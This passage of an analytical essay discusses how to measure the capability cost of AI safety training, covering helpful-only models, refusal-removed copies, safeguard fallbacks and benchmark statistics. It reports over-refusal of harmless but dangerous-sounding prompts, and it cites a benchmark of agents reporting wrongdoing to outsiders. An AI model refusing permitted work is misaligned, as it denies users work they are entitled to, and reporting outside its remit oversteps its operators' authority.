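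This argument works only for tests that a base model can take. A base model barely functions on a job such as finding and fixing a bug over fifty steps, so $G$ is enormous and we can learn almost nothing about $T$ from the comparison. The exam average also didn't reflect a loss that OpenAI reported in the same document. The base model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. It is unclear whether the helpfulness training or the safety training caused the decline.

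### Whether the tax can be negative

Some alignment researchers have used the comparison with the base model to argue that the alignment tax is negative. They point out that the finished GPT-4 was both far more useful and far better aligned than its base model. The leading developers all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they needed it to compete rather than because they feared a catastrophe. OpenAI's o1 was better at reasoning than earlier models and also scored about four times as high on a hard test of jailbreak resistance. The researchers credit both improvements to a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, although OpenAI did not confirm in its public documents that it had used one.

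It would be very good news if they were right. Even a developer that cared only about profit would adopt the safety technique, and the competitive pressure that Leike worried about would encourage its use.

Critics reply that GPT-4 should be compared with a helpful-only model rather than the base model. A helpful-only model is produced by the same process, but with raters who reward helpfulness and ignore harm. Post-training made GPT-4 more useful, and arguably more dangerous, by teaching it to answer questions. It also taught GPT-4 to decline some questions, which made it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. The critics doubt that a helpful-only model would have been any less capable than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

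In one of their examples, a developer scripts an agent to think through the consequences of each action before taking it. This agent will probably outperform one that acts immediately, so the script looks like a safety measure that also improves performance. But a competitor could script its agent to consider only whether each action will work. Compared with that agent, the one that also checks for harm takes a little longer, so the tax is small but positive.

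Supporters of the negative tax accept that many techniques can serve either purpose, but they think the two purposes may be harder to separate in some cases. They suggest that an agent whose goals include other people's interests might also be better at the social reasoning that many jobs require. If removing the concern for others always meant losing the skill too, the helpful-only version would be the weaker model. This is possible, and a good ablation could show it, but the improvement from GPT-4's base model to the finished product does not.

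The choice of comparison also matters for whether developers will keep the safety training. A large improvement over the base model explains why every developer uses RLHF, but that improvement gives them no commercial reason to keep the harmlessness training, because they can train for helpfulness alone.

### Helpful-only models

Developers already have helpful-only models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card mentions a helpful-only version among the variants of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that exist during training. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, which may include versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

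Anthropic's published uses of helpful-only models are mostly tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to help with an attack will fail a test of whether it could help, so testers need a version that will attempt the task. In one evaluation, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. A helpful-only model was also one of the two investigators in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.1's behaviour.

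For ordinary capabilities, however, Anthropic ran every evaluation in the card's capabilities chapter on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. The chapter covers programming, mathematics, office work, health and several other fields. The company thus has a large suite of ordinary tests as well as a helpful-only model. Running the suite on that model would take some computing time, but far less than a second training run. For a developer that wants to claim a near-zero tax, the results would be about the easiest good evidence to produce.

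The strength of the evidence would depend on how the developer made the helpful-only model. Ideally, the developer would leave out only the harmlessness examples and keep the rest of the training, which would make the model close to a counterfactual for that one ingredient. If the developer instead briefly trained the finished model to stop refusing, any damage that safety training had done to other skills would probably remain, so both models would score equally badly and the tax would look like zero. If the developer stopped training the helpful-only model early because it was only for internal tests, its scores would be too low and the tax could look negative.

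A helpful-only model may have had the same training as the released model in honesty, keeping to a task's scope and accepting correction. Comparing the two then measures only how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects benchmark scores, so a developer can't use it to find the effect of deference to human oversight. If both versions start from the same pretrained model, the comparison also leaves out the effect of safety measures in pretraining, such as those OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra.

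### Copies with their refusals removed

Most outside researchers have no access to a developer's helpful-only models. But if the developer has published a model's weights, researchers can use modified copies that rarely refuse requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used such copies in *Who Pays More for Safety?* to study whether safety training disadvantages speakers of some languages more than others.

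They chose this stand-in partly for practical reasons, since they lacked the computing power to train large models with and without safety training, and the developers had not released their safety data. The better reason was that if any outsiders train their own "unaligned" version without knowing the original training recipe, it will differ from the released model in more than the missing safety data. A modified copy avoids this problem because it starts from the released weights.

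Yoon and colleagues took four open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and gave each model and its modified copy prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. They chose these because ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. They used 300 prompts in each of six languages, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The safety cost in a language $L$ is the share of comparisons that the modified copy wins:

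$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{removed}} \succ M_{\text{with}} \mid L)$$

The 58% figure is a win rate, so it does not mean that the model lost 58% of its usefulness. Without ties, 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference.

For most of the models, answer quality fell more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, the released models refused barely more often than the copies, but the judge still often preferred the copies' answers, mainly because they were more practical and thorough, so a test that only counts refusals would miss this loss.

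Yoon and colleagues then checked their stand-in with a small ablation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, adding 20,000 ordinary examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The table gives the estimated drop in benchmark scores from safety training, both for this matched pair and for the modified copy of the larger Qwen3-32B.

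| Language | Matched pair (8B) | Refusals removed (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

Both methods show the largest performance loss in English. This agreement supports using the stand-in, but only for Qwen3, the exception among the four models. The ablation did not test the stand-in on the families behind the main finding, in which other languages lose more. Yoon and colleagues explain that Qwen3's safety behaviour often fails to activate in other languages, so their speakers lose little performance but also get less protection. The 14-point disagreement on Chinese could come from the released model's more intensive Chinese safety training, as they suggest, but the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

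For estimating an alignment tax, the main objection is that removing refusals does not undo safety training. Suppose that safety training costs $r$ points because the model refuses or holds back, and another $k$ points because the training damaged unrelated skills. The tax is $T = r + k$. Removing the refusals afterwards recovers at most $r$. It doesn't repair the damaged skills, and it may do some damage $x$ of its own. The comparison then gives

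$$S(M_{\text{removed}}) - S(M_{\text{with}}) = r - x$$

If $k$ and $x$ are both positive, this estimate is too low by $k + x$. On a mathematics test, where the model has nothing to refuse, $r$ is zero and the comparison gives zero or less, no matter how large the true tax is.

The damage $x$ is sometimes large. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) studied whether agents would report wrongdoing to outsiders while they did the routine job of summarising company documents and writing an internal log. It also recorded how often each agent finished the job. Qwen-Coder-32B finished it 97.3% of the time, and a copy with its refusals removed finished it 74.8% of the time. It is much more likely that the modification harmed the copy than that safety training improved the original. Using the copy as the counterfactual model would therefore probably mistake this harm for a 22.5-point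 benefit of safety training. The effect varied a great deal between models. Completion also fell for the modified Gemma, from 98.9% to 93.0%, but rose for the modified Mistral and Llama.

Yoon and colleagues looked for this kind of damage. On ordinary multilingual tests, the gap between each model and its copy differed between English and the other languages by only 0.6 to 1.9 points on average. That is reassuring for a study that compares languages, because equal damage in every language would largely cancel out, but the damage would remain in an estimate of the tax itself.

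### The same weights with different safeguards

In July 2026 many users believed that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an independent test soon showed the weights had not changed. A classifier that looks for risky requests was passing some of the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic sells the same weights in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted users. Comparing their scores is therefore a controlled experiment that varies the safeguards while keeping the model the same.

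The clearest results come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 5.1 points. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the individual scores, so the gap is about twice the uncertainty in the difference. The card also has rounded scores for the previous version:

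| | Fable | Mythos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| Version 5.1 | 56% | 61% | 5 points |
| Rise | 14 points | 16 points | |

Fable's protections lowered its new score by about five points. Someone following only Fable would have seen a 14-point rise and might have concluded that the protections hadn't lowered the score at all. The reduction was visible only because Anthropic also published a score for the same weights with the safeguards relaxed.

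The five-point gap between Fable and Mythos comes from safeguards and is not an alignment tax, because both models had identical safety training. Any effect of that training on their abilities is present in both scores. If it had lowered Terminal-Bench scores by ten points, both models would have lost those points and the gap would still be 5.1. paddo's subtitle calls the gap "the Five Points Safety Costs", which is reasonable from a customer's point of view but would badly mislead a developer deciding how to train its next model.

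Mythos has safety training of its own. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. When Anthropic launched the previous pair in June, it reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same, but it did not account for the fallback models that respond when a safeguard is triggered.

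It is also slightly unclear whether the Mythos 5.1 tested in this comparison had safeguards. Anthropic's card describes the model as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic tested a copy without safeguards and released one with more permissive ones. If the tested copy had some safeguards, the gap between the two models' scores excludes any drop those safeguards caused.

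However, 5.1 points may overstate how much performance current customers lose. In a footnote that paddo quotes from the launch page, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The company says its newer safeguards mistakenly block 60% fewer harmless requests. paddo thinks none of the benchmark's tasks involve cybersecurity, which would make every intervention a mistake. But the card lists only the fields that the benchmark emphasises, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, so a few tasks may well come close to security work.

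The size of such a gap depends on how often the safeguards fire and on what happens next. If they fire in a share $p$ of trials, then

$$\text{gap} = p\,(s_M - s_F)$$

where $s_M$ is the unrestricted model's success rate on those trials and $s_F$ is the success rate of whatever replaces it. In June, as Digital Applied (2026) reported from the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. R&D World (2026) gives scores from the same card for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the test: 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Dividing the gap of 3.7 points by 0.209 gives a loss of about 18 points on the affected trials.

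That loss is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%, only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5. If the safeguards had fired on a random fifth of the trials, Fable 5 should have lost about one point overall. Perhaps they fired mostly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is particularly weak, or perhaps it is hard to take over another model's half-finished work. Some of the loss may also be chance, since the differences are so small.

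The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 almost disappears on tests that rarely trigger the safeguards. They scored 80.3% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software problems, and both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Anyone who looked only at these two tests would think that the safeguards don't lower scores.

Testers also have to decide how to score a blocked task. paddo quotes Anthropic's statement that on the newer OSWorld test and on AutomationBench, Fable scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Suppose the safeguards intervene on 10% of tasks, and Mythos would solve 60% of those tasks and the fallback model 40%. The gap between Mythos and Fable is then two points if the fallback model answers the blocked tasks and six points if they are scored as zero, with the same weights and safeguards.

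DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's rank in independent tests depended on how testers handled its refusals. The model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 had refused, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions.

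For Anthropic's November release, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 with the label "Default Fallback" and gives it 65 on its index of general ability. That score is for the product customers buy, including any answers from a fallback model, so it could rise if Anthropic loosened the safeguards, without any change to the model's training.

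## Why saturated benchmarks cannot show small losses

Even if a developer trains the counterfactual model, or has a helpful-only model that is close enough, it still has to compare that model with the safety-trained one on a test. Every test has noise, and if safety training lowers the score by less than the noise, the developer can't detect the loss. This is more likely when both models get nearly everything right, because a given loss of ability then lowers the score by fewer points.

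### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the scores are close together but not near that maximum. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the test is saturated. The top five on LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions, were almost as close together, but at around 79%. A new kind of model might score well above the others on LiveBench, but MATH-500 scores are already too close to the maximum for that.

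To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and divide the gap by its estimated standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S_{\text{index}} = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of questions, equal to the square root of the actual number. The index is close to 1 when the five scores differ by less than the noise and close to 0 when they are well spread out. On MATH-500 the gap is 1 point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92.

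The study covered 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The saturation index was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, for 29 of the 60, and at least 0.9 for 14. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

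The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. This counts a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32, which makes the standard error 5.6 times as large and saturation much easier to declare. With all 500 questions counted, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. They report that without it the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation band, out of five. Even so, a low index does not mean that a test can separate the models. With all 500 questions counted, the gap on MATH-500 is 1 point, but it would have to be about 1.4 points to be statistically significant.

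The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench gets 0.99 on the index, but if five developers' models all score about 79% on it, the test could still show that one of them had lost ten points to safety training. How well a test can measure an alignment tax depends on how many questions it has and how close the two models being compared are to its ceiling.

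### The smallest loss a test can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model that answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of 0.69 points. If two models both score near 95% in independent runs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.97 points.

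By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 1.9 points. A true loss of exactly 1.9 points would pass that threshold only half the time, because chance makes the measured loss too small as often as too large. For the loss to pass 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors bigger. This gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of this size would usually reveal:

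$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.98 \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

A true loss of one point would be statistically significant in only about one in six comparisons. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 7,500 questions, because halving the noise takes four times as many questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard language tests were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claimed.

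The formula also understates uncertainty when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the example above, the true minimum detectable effect would be between 4.5 and 7 points.

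Asking each question several times reduces the error only up to a point, because the score still depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. Seven hundred independent tasks would have given a standard error of about 1.9 points. The actual standard error was between 3.5 and 4.5 points, because a given model solves about two-thirds of the tasks either nearly always or almost never.

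### Comparing the models question by question

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, and a good comparison uses this. Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the difference between the scores is small, its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the models' mistakes were unrelated, $d$ would be 9.5% at a score of 95%, and the standard error would again be 0.98 points. But a safety-trained model and its counterfactual share most of their training, so they should make many of the same mistakes. The minimum detectable effect falls from 2.7 points to 1.8 if they disagree on only 4% of the 1,000 questions, and to about 1.3 if they disagree on 2%.

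Suppose that safety training makes a model fail 25 questions it would have answered correctly, and correctly answer 10 it would have failed. Its score drops from 95% to 93.5%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop is well within the noise. McNemar's test looks only at the changed answers: if safety training had no overall effect, the 35 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 10 would happen by chance only about one time in sixty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of this test to detect small losses of accuracy in models modified to run more efficiently. It also notes that answers often flip even when the model is unchanged, so a flipped answer is not in itself evidence of damage.

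Outsiders can rarely do this, because it requires each model's result on every question and developers mostly publish averages. Averages can also hide differences in which questions the models get right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, the share of questions on which the two versions differed was typically about five times the change in the score. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

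### What happens near the ceiling

So far the loss has been a fixed number of points. But safety training presumably affects a model's abilities, and how many points that costs depends on the test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

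where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The table shows what happens when ability drops by 0.2, on the simplifying assumptions that every question is equally difficult and that $a$ is 1. The last column is the number of questions needed to find the loss 80% of the time with two independent runs.

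| Score before the loss | Points lost | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2,300 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4,000 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 12,300 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 36,000 |

Noise shrinks near the ceiling, but the loss in score from a given drop in ability shrinks more. Between a score of 50% and a score of 97%, the standard error falls by a factor of 2.8, while the loss falls by a factor of nearly 8. Detecting the same drop in ability therefore takes about eight times as many questions on a test where the model scores 97% as on one where it scores 50%.

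Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the table is only a rough guide. Even a saturated test may have a few hard questions that would reveal a loss, but hundreds of easy ones dilute their effect on the average. Hofmann and colleagues therefore choose questions that match the model's level. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they got steadier results with a fiftieth of the questions.

The ceiling can also be lower than 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different kinds of task and found that the saturated mathematics tests had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing tests were saturated well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that good writing depends partly on taste, which the prompt doesn't specify. Wrong answer keys also lower the ceiling. If they make 10% of a test's questions impossible to get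 right, a model that scores 88% is only 2 points below the ceiling, even though it seems to have 12 points left to gain.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A claim of near-zero loss often rests on a test that found no significant difference. That result means only that the data don't rule out a loss of zero. If the sample is small, the data may also be compatible with a loss of five points.

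To support the claim, a developer has to turn the question around. It first states a margin $m$, the largest loss it would accept as practically zero, and then checks whether the data rule out any loss bigger than $m$. The standard method is an equivalence test, which rules out differences beyond $m$ in both directions. An alignment tax requires only one direction, since nobody needs protection from an unexpected gain. If the true loss is zero, the number of questions needed to succeed 80% of the time is

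$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

With 4% disagreement, ruling out a loss of more than two points takes about 620 questions, and ruling out more than one point takes about 2,500. The numbers rise steeply if there is a real loss close to the margin. (Singh uses the same formula for the two-directional test and gives its success rate as 80%. It should be about 60%, because both halves have to succeed, and reaching 80% takes about 40% more questions.)

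Singh calculates that a comparison with a margin of two points typically needs 749 questions on GPQA, 1,184 on the school mathematics test GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU. These numbers are based on how often compression changes a model's answers. Safety training may well change more answers, in which case the comparison would need more questions.

GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, has only 198 questions. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 Mini before and after instruction-hierarchy training, both versions scored 0.83 on it. If each model answered every question once, comparing the two averages would reliably detect only a loss of about 10.6 points or more. Even a question-by-question comparison, with the amount of disagreement that Singh found, could rule out only losses bigger than about four points. OpenAI's result is good evidence against a very large loss of scientific knowledge,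 but it can't distinguish a loss of two points from none.

Few researchers state a margin within which they will treat a difference as zero. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin declared in advance or with published question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim. The margins that researchers do state can be generous. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of five points, citing a gap of 30 to 48 points between its two groups of models. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, sets a margin of ten. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, and the paper describes these differences as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A ten-point margin may be reasonable for a test whose difficulty levels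 are only accurate to within ten points. But it would also count an alignment tax of 4.8 points as zero, which a developer deciding whether to train its agents for deference could not accept.

### Two published tables

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make safety training harder to undo. In many models, refusals depend on a small set of neurons, and if an attacker switches those off, the model rarely refuses. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switched them off while training the model to stay safe without them, then switched them back on. This lowered one attack's score against Llama-3-8B from 0.81 to 0.11. They describe the effect on general capabilities as negligible.

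The table gives the change in points on five older multiple-choice tests. The question counts are for the standard public versions, and the minimum detectable effects assume independent runs with scores roughly equal to these models' scores.

| Test | Questions | Minimum detectable effect | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5.8 | 0.00 | +0.60 | −0.09 | −3.67 |
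| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.9 | +9.14 | +13.78 | +11.75 | +14.26 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5.3 | −1.50 | +1.03 | −0.79 | +3.00 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.6 | −1.77 | −3.15 | +0.69 | −0.37 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.9 | −2.25 | −2.02 | −1.18 | +2.32 |

A measured change is statistically significant once it exceeds about 70% of the minimum detectable effect. No change on ARC-Challenge or WinoGrande reaches that threshold, including Llama-3-8B's fall of 3.67 points. These two tests are too small to support a claim that the method causes no losses. MMLU and HellaSwag are large enough to detect losses of two or three points, and they do show such losses in the two smallest models. Llama-3-8B, the largest, gained on HellaSwag. "Negligible" is a fair description of the changes in some models, but a doubtful one for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

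This is a before-and-after comparison, and the training also included some ordinary examples to preserve general skills, so the changes are not purely the effect of safety training. The table shows only one training run for each model. The standard error accounts for the choice of questions but does not measure how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression reversed the ranking of two methods in five of eight comparisons.

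The ceiling hardly affects these small models, most of which score between 50% and 75%, but it would matter for a frontier model. Fable 5.1 scores 94.0% on a version of MMLU translated into 42 languages. If a loss of ability lowers a score of 60% by 3.15 points, the same loss would lower a score of 94% by about 0.8 points, which is about the smallest difference that two independent runs on 14,042 questions can detect.

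The second table is Anthropic's summary of capabilities for Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, Fable 5 scored 98.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 97.5%. Comparing two releases can't measure the tax, but this comparison shows how little a test can detect when scores are this high. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it on 100 hidden puzzles, so the gap amounts to one puzzle. Even if a new model solved none of the puzzles that the old one failed, it would have to fail at least six that the old one solved before a question-by-question comparison showed a statistically significant difference. The test would therefore miss a real loss of three or four points.

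### Losses too small to matter

One reply is that a loss too small to detect is probably too small to worry about. If a test has thousands of questions that resemble a customer's own work, and the results rule out a loss of more than one point, most customers have no reason to care about the exact figure.

The reply is weaker for saturated tests, because a small loss there can accompany a larger one elsewhere. In the earlier calculation, the same drop in ability lowered a score of 97% by 0.6 points and a score of 50% by 5 points. Customers who pay for a frontier model often want it for difficult work, where its success rate is closer to 50%. Even at 97%, a loss of 0.6 points means about 21% more mistakes, which matters if somebody has to find and correct each one. Small losses may also add up when an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

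### Pooled tests and harder tests

Developers rarely rely on a single test, and averaging several can reveal much smaller losses. Averaging seven tests like the one with 1,000 questions lowers the minimum detectable effect from 2.7 points to about one. This works well when safety training slightly lowers scores on every test, but it can hide a concentrated loss, since a five-point drop on one of the seven tests would lower the average by only 0.7 points. Averaging also can't restore sensitivity that has been lost because scores on all the tests are near the ceiling. Looking at each test separately raises the risk of false positives. With twenty independent tests and no real losses, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant.

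The average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's table, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B all have a lower average after the training if TruthfulQA is left out, but a higher one if it is included, which makes the tax appear negative. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is close to what training for honesty is supposed to prevent. Anyone measuring how much capability is lost in safety training should probably report it separately.

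Developers also report results on harder tests that are not saturated. In September 2026, the ceiling was not a problem for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows on which it scored 31.4%. But hard tests are expensive to write and run, and many are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Given Anthropic's reported standard errors, the minimum detectable effect between two independent scores is about 7 points, even with 15 attempts at each task. FrontierSWE v2 has only 34 tasks, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each.

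A few tests are both hard and large. Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark checks a model's work on each legal assignment against dozens of criteria. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on 1,235 assignments. The model met 90.81% of the criteria on average but passed every criterion on 19.09% of the assignments, so how close a model is to the ceiling depends partly on the scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and Akhtar and colleagues gave it a saturation index of only 0.22. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on it with tools in September, and Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 reported 74.2% in November. At that level, comparing two independent runs could still reveal a loss of about 3.5 points, and comparing them question by question could reveal a smaller one.

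Tests like these are useful for only a limited time. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be much harder than ARC-AGI-1, but by September the four models in Anthropic's summary had scored between 89.2% and 92.5% on it.

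## How changes in testing conditions move scores between versions

A loss of ability is easier to see on harder tests. But in many of them the model works through a long task using supporting software, so the score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses to draw out the model's ability. A score records what the model did under one set of conditions, which may be less than it can do with good elicitation. For example, a model may fail a problem well within its ability because it ran out of time or lost its notes halfway through.

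Write $S(M, c)$ for the score of model $M$ under conditions $c$. If a developer tested its old model under $c_{\text{old}}$ and tests the new one under $c_{\text{new}}$, the change in score has two parts:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{S(M_{\text{new}}, c_{\text{new}}) - S(M_{\text{new}}, c_{\text{old}})}_{\text{conditions}} + \underbrace{S(M_{\text{new}}, c_{\text{old}}) - S(M_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{old}})}_{\text{models}}$$

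The first part is the term $e$ in the earlier sum of causes. The second contains everything that happened in training. A tester who still has the old setup could separate them by also running the new model under the old conditions.

### What changes from one version to the next

Anthropic's standard configuration for the tests in its September card is maximum reasoning effort, default sampling settings and an average over five trials, but many of the tests depart from it. Campsie and colleagues found that developers reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools, reasoning effort or task subsets.

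The table shows how far such changes can move a score while the model's weights stay the same. The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the third from Cursor, which makes a code editor. The other figures are Anthropic's.

| What changed | Test and model | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 17.5% at low, 62.7% at maximum |
| Tools | Chartography (reading charts), Fable 5.1 | 42.6% without, 86.2% with |
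| Access to the internet and to past versions of the code | SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% with, 73.0% without |
| Attempts | Toolathlon (using office and web software), Fable 5.1 | 77.8% on average, 81.5% if one success in three is enough |
| Edition of the test | Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 | 84.3% on version 2.1, 42.0% on version 4.0 |

The form of the input also affects scores. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Databricks gave Fable 5 the pages as images and measured 57.9%. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the same weights, the extracted text and measured 67.1%.

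Scores can also change depending on whether safeguards are on. On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its safeguards active. Anthropic compared this with Mythos 5's score of 79.3% from an earlier card, which it had measured without safeguards. The safeguards ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and Anthropic counted those as failures. If the model had completed all four successfully, it would have scored 79.0%, reducing the gap from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

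### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. The score measures how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed Sol's low score largely to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3%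 to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found an effect at least as large when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

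| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

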